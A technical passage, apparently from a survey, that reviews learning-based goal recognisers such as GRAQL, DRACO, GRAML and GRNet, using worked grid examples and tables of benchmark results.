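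The KL-based score may be less reliable because detours lead into states that the learner rarely visited. Suppose a state has a value of 0.01 for one action and 0 for the rest. MaxUtil adds only 0.01 for that action, but dividing by the sum of the state's values turns the same entry into a probability of 1. States with almost no learned values can therefore affect the KL-based score as much as states the learner visited often.

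### Why 500 episodes could be enough

Amado and colleagues describe their trained learners as poor at reaching the goals. They compared learners after 500, 10,000 and 30,000 training episodes by having them follow their highest-valued actions. The plans differed in length by only about 5%, and more training did not always help. Some learners drifted away from the goal after 500 episodes, and some had overfitted to one solution after 30,000. The researchers suggest that reaching the goal at least once is often what matters.

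A table of action values can be good enough to recognise a goal even if it is too inaccurate to guide a learner there. A learner walking to the grocery needs a good action in every cell along the way, and one bad entry can send it in circles. Recognition only requires the observed steps to score better in the table for the true goal than in the others.

Suppose values have spread only to the cells within four moves of each destination. A learner starting from home, six moves away, would have no values to guide it. But the table for the grocery gives 72.9 for the move north from (2,0), while the table for the workplace gives 0, because the move leads to a cell whose value is still 0. Incomplete training has widened the margin from 13.9 to 72.9. It also makes Divergence Point useful, since the move now has a probability of 0 for a commuter.

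It also helps that the plans in these tests are short, averaging between 8 steps in Blocks and 12.4 in SkGrid. In a much larger environment, a learner that starts with random actions might not reach the goal once in 500 episodes, which would leave its table full of zeros. Later users have trained GRAQL for longer. Nageris and colleagues used 100,000 episodes in their grid tests, and the example in *GRLib*, a PyPI package that includes GRAQL, uses 100,000 steps per goal.

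### What GRAQL needs

GRAQL does not need a written domain model, but it does need an environment to practise in. Amado and colleagues point out in their survey of model-free methods that recognisers based on reinforcement learning assume a simulator that can supply unlimited data. The 2022 tests used PDDLGym, which builds practice environments from PDDL files, so someone still had to write those files even though GRAQL never read them. GRAQL saves more work where a simulator already exists, or where the learner can safely practise in the real environment.

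Training all the tables takes more computation than running a planner once for each goal. Recognition then takes only a few lookups per observation, with no planning. A table also covers every state the learner has practised in, so the observed agent can start from any of them. But a new candidate goal needs a new table, and a change in the environment can make the old ones wrong. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) lists extensive training and sensitivity to such changes as weaknesses of GRAQL and its successors.

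The learner must also visit enough of the states in which the observed agent might appear. On a small grid with about 200 states (49 cells and four facing directions), Elhadad and colleagues found that GRAQL needed around 200,000 visits to state-action pairs before its values settled, which took about 300 seconds per goal.

A table stores separate values for each state, so what is learned in one arrangement of blocks doesn't carry over to a nearly identical one. Six blocks can form 4,051 arrangements of towers, and ten can form almost 59 million. If states are continuous, like the joint angles of a robot arm, GRAQL can't list them unless someone first divides them into intervals.

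## One neural policy per goal: DRACO

GRAQL's tables are poorly suited to smooth robot-arm movement and camera images. Nageris and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks in a recogniser called DRACO (Deep Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization). DRACO still learns a separate policy for each candidate goal by trial and error in a simulator, but its input can be positions, velocities or images.

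### Why tables fail

Dividing a continuous space into cells makes a table possible, but small cells soon become too numerous. Nageris and colleagues chose cells 0.03 cm wide when they ran GRAQL on a robot arm, and a cube 30 cm on each side contains a billion cells of that width. Large cells group positions that require different movements. Images are harder still, because changing a single pixel creates a new state.

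Continuous actions also cause problems. The Q-learning rule needs the highest value among all the actions available in the next state, but infinitely many actions can't be checked one by one. An observed movement also almost never matches a learned one exactly, even if the two are very close. GRAQL's KL-based score often did poorly on the arm for this reason, so Nageris and colleagues replaced it there with the average distance between actions.

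A neural network computes its output from its input using a fixed set of learned numbers, so its size doesn't depend on the number of states. Similar inputs usually produce similar outputs, so the network can give a sensible output for a position that wasn't in its training data.

### An actor and a critic for each goal

DRACO trains two networks per goal, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy: it takes a state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The critic estimates the future reward from that state. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training raises the probability that the actor gives to that action. The experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

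The reward for each action is minus the distance that remains to the goal:

R_G(s, a) = −‖s′ − G‖₁

Here s′ is the state after the action, and the double bars add up the differences in each coordinate. On the open grid, this sum is the number of moves left. A walker who goes north from (2,0) receives −3 when training for the grocery and −5 when training for the workplace. DRACO's learner therefore gets feedback on every move, whereas GRAQL's gets no reward until it reaches the goal. However, DRACO's reward requires a measurable distance to the goal. A wall can also make that distance misleading, since the way round it may begin with a step away from the goal.

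Nageris and colleagues point out that the policies don't have to be optimal. Each one only has to resemble an agent pursuing its own goal more than it resembles agents pursuing the others. Equally short routes can still cause problems, because a network may arbitrarily learn one of them. If the grocery policy learns to go north first, two moves east will count against the grocery, which is right for the park walker. If it learns to go east first, it won't reflect the walker's habit. DRACO has no recordings of the walker, so whether the policy matches that habit is down to chance.

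### Two distances from the same policy

To compare a record with a policy, DRACO measures how far each observed action is from what the policy would do in the same state, then averages over the record. Nageris and colleagues propose two measures:

Wasserstein-style distance = average of |aᵢ − ãᵢ|, where ãᵢ is an action sampled from π_G in state sᵢ

Z-score distance = average of |aᵢ − μ_G(sᵢ)| / σ_G(sᵢ)

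The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. DRACO estimates it from a single sampled action per step, so the result varies a little from run to run. The Z-score is the distance between the observed action and the mean μ of the policy's actions, measured in standard deviations σ of those actions.

DRACO then converts the distances Δ into probabilities with a soft minimum, which gives smaller distances larger shares:

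P(O | G) = exp(−Δ_G) / Σ exp(−Δ_G′)

The sum runs over all candidate goals G′. Suppose the observed action is 0.4 on some scale of force. The policy for goal A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and goal B's has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For simplicity, the first row of the table gives the observed action's distance from each mean instead of from a sampled action. The last row shows what Bayes' rule would give if the policies were normal distributions.

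| Measure | Goal A | Goal B | Probability of A, with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Z-score | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Probability density | 2.42 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The Z-scores tie because the action is one standard deviation from both means. But goal A's policy concentrates its actions in a narrower range, so it makes an action at that point three times as likely as the other policy does. The Z-score doesn't reflect this difference, and a policy with a large standard deviation will get a low Z-score for almost anything the agent does. The plain distance slightly favours A.

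Neither version of P(O | G) is a true likelihood, because the soft minimum makes the probabilities sum to 1 over the goals rather than over all the records that an agent with goal G might produce. The result also depends on the scale of the actions. If the same forces were written in units a tenth of the size, the plain distances would be 1 and 3, and the probability of A would rise from 0.55 to 0.88. Because DRACO averages over the record, evidence doesn't build up. Two observed actions like this one would still give 0.55, while multiplying the densities would raise 0.75 to 0.90.

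For records that contain states but no actions, Nageris and colleagues suggest using the critic. The distance is then 1 divided by the sum of the critic's values for the observed states. Since all the rewards are zero or negative, a better total such as −10 gives −0.1, which is lower than the −0.05 from a total of −20. The formula would become unreliable if errors in the critic made a total positive.

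### Grid tests and the claim of dominance

Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO on 540 problem instances in two environments. One was MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds in which an agent can turn, move forward or wait. The other was a simulated Panda robot arm reaching for a coloured sphere. To avoid testing DRACO on its own policies, they generated the observed behaviour with a different algorithm, A2C. But A2C is also an actor-critic method, so the behaviour still came from reinforcement learners rather than people.

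MiniGrid had three tasks: an open grid with two goals, an open grid with three, and a grid with three goals and lava cells. DRACO took images as input, GRAQL took coordinates and direction, and Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based recogniser used a complete PDDL model. All three recognisers had perfect scores when half or more of the steps were visible. The table gives their F1-scores on shorter records, with confidence in brackets. Confidence is the gap between the two highest goal probabilities, divided by the highest.

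| Task | Steps visible | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, three goals | 10% | 0.60 (81%) | 0.56 (5%) | 0.87 (70%) |
| Open, two goals | 10% | 1.00 (77%) | 0.75 (13%) | 0.67 (0%) |
| Open, three goals | 10% | 1.00 (78%) | 0.64 (6%) | 0.52 (0%) |
| Lava, three goals | 30% | 0.90 (64%) | 0.80 (8%) | 1.00 (55%) |
| Open, two goals | 30% | 1.00 (65%) | 1.00 (12%) | 0.83 (30%) |
| Open, three goals | 30% | 1.00 (38%) | 1.00 (11%) | 0.77 (30%) |

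At 10 and 30% observability, DRACO matched or beat GRAQL, but the planner did better than DRACO in the lava task at both levels. Nageris and colleagues' claim that DRACO's results "dominate" those of the other two at these levels is therefore not true of the planner. The planner also included the true goal among its answers every time. Returning tied goals lowered its F1-score on the open grids. Each row covers only ten settings, so DRACO's 0.60 means six correct answers out of ten.

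Path cost is more informative in the lava task. An agent taking a shortest path can hide its goal for at most 5 of 11 steps there, compared with 6 of 9 on the open grids. DRACO's perfect scores on the open grids are harder to explain. With 10% of the steps visible, the planner could not separate the two goals in any of the ten settings, yet DRACO was right every time. The images may have contained information that the planner lacked. PPO and A2C may also have learned the same preferences among equally short routes, in which case DRACO would do less well with agents that have other preferences.

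### High confidence, right or wrong

DRACO's average confidence was 71%, compared with 9% for GRAQL and 13% for the planner. The planner's figure is puzzling because its six values in the table average 31%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the large gap between DRACO and GRAQL, which Nageris and colleagues count as an advantage.

But confidence is useful only if it tracks how often the recogniser is right. DRACO was most confident in the lava task with 10% of the steps visible, where it also made the most mistakes. Its confidence there was 81%, which with three candidates puts the leading goal's probability at roughly 0.72 to 0.84, but it was right 60% of the time. On the open grid with three goals, its confidence fell from 78% to 38% when it saw more of the route, although all its answers were correct in both cases.

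The size of the gap also depends on formulas that have little to do with the evidence. GRAQL turns values into probabilities in a way that makes its policies nearly uniform, and a different β in the planner's formula could have narrowed its gap with DRACO without changing any of the planner's answers.

### A robot arm with missing and wasteful steps

The Panda arm has continuous states and actions. Nageris and colleagues tested tasks with two, three and four candidate goals, again with ten settings each. In the four-goal task, a direct movement can leave the goal unclear for 7 of its 8 steps, while in the two-goal task a single step is enough to identify the goal.

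DRACO's F1-scores were similar to or higher than GRAQL's, and often much higher. DRACO improved as more of the movement became visible, but GRAQL stayed about the same even when all of it was, which suggests that GRAQL had not learned the task well. More training helped GRAQL, but it needed far more than DRACO did.

In these tests, noise in the form of suboptimal actions at 10 or 20% of the states barely affected DRACO. The Wasserstein-style distance did better than the Z-score with noisy records and with less than half of the movement visible. It was also slightly ahead after fewer than 125,000 training episodes, while the Z-score led after more than 150,000. Nageris and colleagues attribute the change to the policy's standard deviation, which takes longer to settle than its mean.

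The arm tests compared DRACO only with GRAQL, which had to use a discrete version of the space. Nageris and colleagues left out the planner because it needs a PDDL model, which is difficult to write for continuous movement. But goal mirroring had handled continuous spaces without such a model since 2017, and Tesch and colleagues have since compared several recognisers of that kind. The arm results therefore support choosing DRACO over a tabular recogniser, but they don't show whether it beats one that uses a motion planner.

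*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, a benchmark whose authors include Nageris and Mirsky, later tested DRACO on four continuous tasks with three to nine candidate goals. These are the shares of problems it got right when it saw the opening stretch of each trajectory:

| Task | 30% visible | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm | 90.0% | 86.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Parking a car | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
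| Maze with four rooms | 55.9% | 79.2% | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| Maze with a central obstacle | 57.3% | 80.8% | 91.5% | 87.2% |

Goals are harder to recognise early in the mazes, probably because different goals share the same initial route. Maze trips take about 80 steps, compared with about 20 for the arm, and some goals have two distinct routes. The benchmark uses the same collection of trained agents to generate the observed behaviour and to support the recognisers, so these figures may overstate DRACO's performance.

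### What DRACO costs

Nageris and colleagues measured the costs as follows:

| | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training time | 13.5 minutes | 1,108 minutes | None |
| Storage | 8 MB | About 3,190 MB | Not reported |
| Time per query | About 0.12 s | About 0.1 s | About 2 s |

DRACO trained about 80 times faster than GRAQL, which took more than 18 hours. The algorithm accounts for only part of the difference, because DRACO ran on the server's GPU and GRAQL ran on the same server's CPU. GRAQL also needed about 3.4 minutes to load each table before it could recognise goals, while DRACO's networks loaded in seconds.

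The storage figure may not apply to other versions. Elhadad and colleagues, whose imitation policies beat DRACO on the arm with 2% of the trajectory visible, report about 200 MB for DRACO and 3,000 MB for GRAQL. Even at 200 MB, DRACO's networks take up far less space than GRAQL's tables.

Once trained, DRACO recognises goals about 17 times faster than the planner, so it suits systems that will need to recognise the same goals many times. Each new goal requires a new pair of networks.

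### Adding up a critic's values

A neural recogniser can also use GRAQL's simplest score, MaxUtil. *Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains a simulated wheeled robot to drive to random destinations. The network's input includes the destination's direction and distance, so one trained system can score any candidate goal on the map. The learning algorithm, TD3, trains two critics to estimate the value of each action and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The recogniser adds up these values along the observed path, as MaxUtil does.

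Summed values can favour a goal simply because it is close. On the grid, GRAQL's values would give a bakery at (3,0) a score of 252 after the moves east, east, north, and the grocery 198, even though the walker has just turned away from the bakery. DRACO's main distances avoid this bias because they compare actions rather than values.

Fang and colleagues tested five candidate goals in a static and a dynamic environment, with 100 runs per condition. They removed observations either evenly, as if the sensor sampled less often, or in continuous blocks, as if it had failed for a while.

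| Missing observations | Share visible | Static: accuracy | Static: F1 | Dynamic: accuracy | Dynamic: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 5% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Evenly spread | 50% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| In blocks | 5% | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| In blocks | 50% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Evenly spread gaps had little effect on accuracy, since even 5% of the observations still outlined the whole route. Long gaps reduced it more. Fang and colleagues describe accuracy in the static environment as above 90% for both kinds of gap, but it was 83% with long gaps at the lowest visibility.

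Accuracy here counts correctly rejected goals, so with five candidates a recogniser that always names one wrong goal scores 60%. This happened in a static-environment test with half the observations visible and strong Poisson noise (random errors with a tenth of the signal's power). The recogniser's accuracy was 0.60 but its F1-score was 0.00, because it never found the true goal. Fang and colleagues still include this result when they state that accuracy stayed above 60%. The table gives the same two figures for the static environment with noise 10,000 times weaker, but these may be an error, since the F1-score in the dynamic environment was 0.81 at that noise level.

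The recogniser performed better with other kinds of noise. Under strong Gaussian noise, again with half the observations visible, its F1-score was 0.80 in the static environment and 0.69 in the dynamic one. It typically took 10 to 11 seconds to settle on the right goal, which meant choosing it for three consecutive time steps. Fang and colleagues tested no other recogniser on these routes, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from the neural network and how much from the five goals being easy to tell apart.

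## Goals that appear after training: goal-conditioned and metric-learning recognisers

GRAQL and DRACO need separate training for each candidate goal, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long or keeps changing. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, give the example of a service robot that works out which recipe a cook is following. If someone adds a recipe to the book, a planner-based robot needs only a description of the finished dish, but a robot that uses DRACO has to train in the simulator again, possibly for hours.

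### Learning the environment before the goals

Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, call this problem Online Dynamic Goal Recognition. The environment stays the same, but the list of candidate goals changes. They write a problem as

(T, (G₁, O₁), (G₂, O₂), …)

T contains the environment's states and actions, G₁ is the first set of candidate goals, and O₁ contains the records that arrive while G₁ is active. G₂ then replaces G₁, though the two may overlap. The recogniser must explain each record with a goal from the active set.

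This divides the work into three phases:

1. Domain learning lasts from receiving the environment until the recogniser is ready for goals.
2. Goal adaptation lasts from receiving a set of goals until it is ready for observations.
3. Inference lasts from receiving a record until it returns a goal.

Planner-based recognisers do most of their computation during inference, while GRAQL and DRACO do most of theirs during goal adaptation. If goals change often, it makes sense to move as much computation as possible into domain learning, which happens only once.

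Shamir and colleagues do this by training Q-tables for a few base goals. When a new goal arrives, the recogniser builds a table for it from a weighted mix of the existing ones:

Q_new(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Suppose the base goals are the grocery at (3,3) and the workplace at (3,−3), and someone adds the bakery at (3,0), halfway between them. Mixing the fully learned tables from earlier with equal weights gives a walker at home values of 59.0 for east, 53.4 for north or south, and 47.8 for west, which correctly favours east. But at (3,1), one move north of the bakery, the mixed table gives 74.5 for north and 72.9 for south, so it favours moving away from the bakery towards the grocery. No fixed pair of positive weights gives the right move both there and at (3,−1). The mixed table may still be good enough to recognise someone approaching from the west.

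Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) point out in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* that mixing tables quickly produces a policy for a new goal, but that the method was limited to empty grids with discrete states and goals. Walls would make mixing harder, because reaching a new goal may take moves that none of the base goals need.

### One policy for every goal

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal as an input along with the state. On the grid, the input would be the walker's position and the destination's coordinates. Training sets a different goal in each episode and maximises the expected reward over all of them:

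J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, g)]

The expectation is over goals g and the trajectories the policy produces. After training, adding the bakery only requires entering (3,0) as the destination.

Elhadad and Mirsky trained such a policy to move a ball through a simulated maze with four rooms. The reward was −1 at every step until the ball came within half a metre of the goal, so most early attempts gave the learner no useful signal. So they used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful route to a place the learner did reach. If a learner sets out for the grocery and ends up at (2,3), the attempt becomes an example of how to reach (2,3).

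The general policy came close to its best performance for all goals after about 2 million updates. Elhadad and Mirsky also trained two policies for a single goal in the far corner. One converged after 200,000 to 300,000 updates, while the other still hadn't after 2 million. At the faster run's rate, training separate policies for seven to ten goals would take as many updates as training the general policy. This estimate is rough because it rests on one goal and one successful run, and the experiment measured how well the policies reached goals, not how well they recognised them.

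*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026) compares the recognition scores of GC-AURA, a goal-conditioned recogniser, with those of a version of DRACO that used the same learning algorithm. GC-AURA learned to move a simulated Panda arm to random positions. The comparison used 20 problems with four candidate goals and 10% of each trajectory visible.

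GC-AURA needed about 1,400 training iterations to reach goals well, while DRACO needed about 400 per goal, or 1,600 for a four-goal problem. The general policy therefore took less training even for a single problem of that size. GC-AURA also achieved a perfect F-score after 600 iterations, before it could reach goals well, while DRACO's policies did not match this after 400 iterations each. This may be because a shared network makes similar errors for every goal, and these cancel out when the recogniser compares goals. Separately trained networks can differ for reasons unrelated to the goals.

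Elhadad and colleagues also report that GC-AURA was less sensitive than DRACO to random actions by the observed agent. However, their definition of noise appears to be reversed. Taken literally, it would mean that an agent with 0% noise always acted at random, which would make perfect recognition impossible.

### When the environment changes too

General Dynamic Goal Recognition lets both the goals and the environment change between problems. Elhadad and colleagues handle this with meta-learning, which trains a network on many related environments to find a good starting point for further training. Their recogniser, Meta-AURA, still trains a policy for each new goal, starting from this network instead of from scratch.

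The meta-training used small grids with different goals and lava cells, and mazes of different sizes and layouts. The table gives F-scores for new problems, with ten problems per row:

| Environment | Candidates | Steps visible | Meta-AURA: training per goal | Meta-AURA: F-score | DRACO: training per goal | DRACO: F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 2 | 10% | 100 iterations | 0.90 | 350 iterations | 1.00 |
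| MiniGrid | 3 | 10% | 100 iterations | 0.90 | 350 iterations | 0.90 |
| Four-room maze | 2 | 1% | 500 iterations | 0.90 | 1,000 iterations | 0.40 |
| Four-room maze | 3 | 1% | 500 iterations | 0.90 | 1,000 iterations | 0.40 |
| Four-room maze | 2 | 3% | 500 iterations | 1.00 | 1,000 iterations | 0.90 |
| Four-room maze | 3 | 3% | 500 iterations | 1.00 | 1,000 iterations | 0.90 |

Meta-AURA cut training per goal by 50% to about 70%, excluding meta-training, which took another 150 iterations in MiniGrid and 50 in the mazes. It did at least as well as DRACO in every row but one. The largest difference is at 1% visibility, where DRACO did worse than guessing between two goals. With ten problems per row, though, a single answer changes the F-score by 0.10.

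The environments must also have the same states and actions, so a recogniser trained on mazes won't work on a robot arm. The paper's example of a robot assistant that helps with baking and then with finding a book makes this limit seem looser than it is.

### GRAML: comparing trajectories

GRAML (Goal Recognition As Metric Learning) learns to judge whether two trajectories lead to the same goal. To add a goal, it needs one or more example trajectories instead of a new policy.

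During domain learning, reinforcement learners practise reaching a set of base goals and then generate trajectories. GRAML removes parts of these and sorts them into pairs, labelled y = 1 if both lead to the same goal and y = 0 otherwise. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings v and w is

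ŷ = exp(−Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ|)

It is 1 when the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Two trajectories whose embeddings are 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.90. The loss is 0.10 if they share a goal, but 2.35 if they don't. Training therefore moves the embeddings of trajectories with the same goal closer together and those of trajectories with different goals further apart.

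During recognition, GRAML cuts the examples for each candidate goal to the length of the observed record and embeds them all. It then returns the goal whose examples are most similar to the record on average.

Shamir and Mirsky tested two versions. BG-GRAML trains a separate policy for each base goal and gets examples of new goals from an expert or a planner. GC-GRAML trains one goal-conditioned policy, which also generates the examples. GC-GRAML therefore needs an environment where such a policy can learn to reach any goal, while BG-GRAML can add a goal wherever an expert or a planner can supply a trajectory. Both need a simulator for domain learning.

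The examples also affect how GRAML treats habits. If the only example for the grocery is one of the park walker's trips, two moves east will probably look more like a trip to work. But if the example is an arbitrary shortest route, GRAML may be less likely to recognise the goal of shoppers who take a different one. Training on varied routes should reduce this problem. In one maze test, GRAML gave similar embeddings to two very different trajectories with the same goal, although this tolerance could also make a real habit harder to detect.

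### Accuracy and time to add a goal

Shamir and Mirsky used six environments: two versions of MiniGrid, two mazes, a car-parking task and the Panda arm. Each environment had about 200 problems with three to nine candidate goals. They compared BG-GRAML with GRAQL and DRACO, and GC-GRAML with GC-DRACO, a version of DRACO that uses one goal-conditioned policy. Each cell gives GRAML's accuracy first, then the other recogniser's.

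| Environment | Recognisers | First 30% visible | First 70% visible | Random 30% visible | All visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | BG-GRAML / GRAQL | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Mazes | BG-GRAML / DRACO | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Parking | GC-GRAML / GC-DRACO | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Panda arm | GC-GRAML / GC-DRACO | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

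BG-GRAML usually performed slightly worse than the recognisers that had trained on the actual candidate goals, which seems a small loss in performance for avoiding that training. GC-GRAML's clearest lead was in parking. The table also shows that results depend heavily on which steps are missing. GC-GRAML identified 84% of parking goals from a random 30% of the steps, but only 43% from the first 30%.

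In the parking task, BG-GRAML's accuracy improved with more base goals and fell with more candidate goals. Choosing the base goals is an unsolved problem, because the network may fail on goals in regions its training didn't cover.

BG-GRAML can add goals without further computation if an expert provides the examples. Producing examples with a planner in MiniGrid took an average of 75 seconds per goal. GC-GRAML took 36 seconds to prepare a set of parking goals and 87 seconds for the arm. GRAQL and DRACO exceeded a two-hour limit, and DRACO took ten hours to train for five parking goals.

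Shamir and Mirsky also list GC-DRACO as exceeding the limit during goal adaptation. This is odd, because GC-DRACO trains its policy once during domain learning and should then accept new goals almost immediately. The figures show that GRAML adds goals much faster than recognisers that train a separate policy for each goal, but they don't show that it is faster than a goal-conditioned recogniser.

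### Shared software, surprising scores

These papers use different goals, training budgets and observed agents, so their results are hard to compare. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* describes two software packages that address this. One, gr-envs, adapts simulators built for reinforcement learning so that researchers can choose the goals. The other, gr-libs, contains GRAQL, DRACO, GC-DRACO, GC-AURA and both versions of GRAML, along with a fixed set of problems and trained agents. It reports accuracy and the time spent in each phase.

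The packages make it possible to run different recognisers on the same goals and records. These are the shares of problems they got right after seeing the first half of each trajectory:

| Task | DRACO | BG-GRAML | GC-GRAML | GC-AURA | GC-DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm | 86.0% | 95.0% | 98.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Parking | 95.0% | 87.8% | 62.3% | 52.9% | 53.8% |
| Maze with four rooms | 79.2% | 79.8% | 73.6% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
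| Maze with a central obstacle | 80.8% | 41.6% | 51.5% | 25.4% | 25.7% |

GC-AURA and GC-DRACO did well on the arm but were close to guessing in the mazes. Their maze scores were the same whether they were given 30% of the trajectory or all of it, so they probably made little or no use of the observations. Too little training may be part of the reason. The benchmark's goal-conditioned agents trained for 1 million steps, while Elhadad and Mirsky's policy needed about 2 million updates in a similar maze. But GC-GRAML also relies on a goal-conditioned policy, and it recognised 97% of goals in the four-room maze when given the whole trajectory, so the problem may be how the other two compare actions, or the software.

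The parking results also differ here. GC-GRAML again beat GC-DRACO, but DRACO with a separate policy for each goal beat both by more than 30 points. Results for the same recogniser can also vary widely between papers. With the first 30% of an arm movement visible, GC-GRAML scored 45% in Shamir and Mirsky's tests and 82% in the benchmark.

The benchmark includes no planner-based recognisers, so it can't show whether these methods are better than planning for a new goal when it appears.

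### The list is still closed

In Online Dynamic Goal Recognition, the candidate list can change between problems, but someone still has to supply it. Gusmão and colleagues' tests also required language models to choose from a given set of goals, although the models could in principle name any goal.

Suppose the walker is going to a library that isn't on the list. A goal-conditioned policy trained on the whole grid could score the library as easily as the grocery, but the recogniser won't consider the library until someone adds it to the list. GRAML could partly solve this, because its similarity scores don't have to sum to 1 across the candidates. If a record resembled none of the examples, the recogniser could return "none of these". As designed, though, GRAML returns the closest goal on the list, even when the match is poor.

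## Classifiers and process models trained on labelled traces

GRAML can add a goal from a few example trajectories, but it needs a simulator to learn how to compare them. Many organisations have no simulator or domain model but keep records of what people did and which goals they achieved. A recogniser can learn from these labelled traces without training a policy.

### One output per goal

The simplest version is a classifier, a neural network that reads a trace and outputs a probability for each candidate goal. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the known goals. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019) list Min and colleagues (2014) among the first to recognise goals with a neural network alone. Min and colleagues predicted the objectives of people playing the game Crystal Island. In 2016 they switched to a long short-term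 memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the sequence. Both systems used hand-designed features instead of raw mouse clicks and key presses, and Min and colleagues did not systematically compare either with a planner-based recogniser.

Maynard and colleagues compared neural networks with methods based on plan costs in five simulated domains. For navigation, they used 20 StarCraft maps with five possible destinations each, and compared several networks with Masters and Sardina's method, which used precomputed path costs. For hacking, cooking, block-stacking and package delivery, they compared a small network with Ramírez and Geffner's method. The networks identified goals more accurately and earlier, although Maynard and colleagues had expected plan costs to work better.

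The navigation test favoured the networks in one respect. Three of the four were trained and tested on the same map with the same five destinations, whereas path costs can be computed for any map. The fourth was trained on many maps and gave a probability to every cell, so it could handle new destinations. Maynard and colleagues call their results preliminary. They showed the recognisers only the start of each plan, so the results don't cover records with gaps.

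In *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020) also compared planning with learned classifiers for financial applications. They used an LSTM and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They conclude that planner-based recognisers are ready for some financial tasks, so their comparison gives less reason to abandon planning than Maynard and colleagues' does.

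Most of these classifiers have a fixed output for each goal, so adding a goal means changing the network and retraining it. GRAQL and DRACO also need more training when a goal is added.

### GRNet predicts facts instead of goals

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2023) presents GRNet, a system that avoids this retraining. Its network has one output for each fact that could be part of a goal, such as "block C is on block B". These facts can combine into a huge number of goals, so one network can serve every goal in a domain.

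GRNet takes only the names of the observed actions. It turns each name into a list of numbers, and an LSTM reads these lists in order. An attention layer then weighs the contribution of each action and combines them into one summary of the trace. From this summary, the network gives each fact f a score o_f between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the goal. A candidate goal's score is the sum of its facts' scores:

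score(G) = Σ o_f, over the facts f in G

Chiari and colleagues give an example with 22 blocks, which have 506 possible facts. The observer sees the agent pick up C, stack it on B and pick up F. One candidate goal is a tower with F on C and C on B. GRNet scores F on C at 0.017 and C on B at 1.000, for a total of 1.017. The other candidate has G on H and H on F, which score 0.000 and 0.003. GRNet chooses the first tower, almost entirely because C is already on B.

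Adding a candidate goal only requires summing a different set of scores. But a sum can favour longer goals. For example, "C on B and F on C" can never score lower than "C on B", because no fact has a negative score.

### What 55,000 examples buy

Chiari and colleagues trained a separate GRNet network for each of six planning domains, with 55,000 examples per domain. They had no recordings of real agents, so they used a planner to generate the plans and then kept a random 30 to 70% of the actions in each. GRNet needs no domain model during recognition, but someone had to write one so that the planner could generate the training data. A different planner generated the test plans, which makes the test more demanding because a network could otherwise benefit from learning patterns specific to one planner.

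The table compares GRNet with the landmark recogniser run with its uniqueness score. It gives the average share of problems each got right across the six domains, with partial credit for ties. The last column adds the two recognisers' scores after putting them on the same scale.

| Actions visible | Landmarks | GRNet | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 30% | 51.1% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
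| 50% | 67.7% | 80.4% | 88.3% |
| 70% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| 100% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 97.8% |

GRNet was also faster, averaging 0.06 seconds per problem against 1.16 for the landmark recogniser. Its lead in accuracy varied widely between domains. With 30% of the actions visible, it was 27 points ahead in an air-travel domain but only one point ahead in Satellite, which involves scheduling observations from space. With the whole plan visible, the landmark recogniser had the true goal among its top-ranked answers in 98.3% of problems, against 94.4% for GRNet, but it returned more ties.

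The combined recogniser did better than either one alone in every domain and at every level of visibility, which suggests that the two recognisers make different mistakes. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) applies the same idea differently by giving a neural network plan costs as part of its input, which improved its goal predictions.

GRNet's accuracy depends heavily on the amount of training data. When Chiari and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the examples for Satellite, it was right less than 40% of the time, even with 70% of the plan visible. The landmark recogniser, which needs no training examples, was right 92% of the time with the same share of the plan visible. But doubling GRNet's full training set improved its accuracy only slightly.

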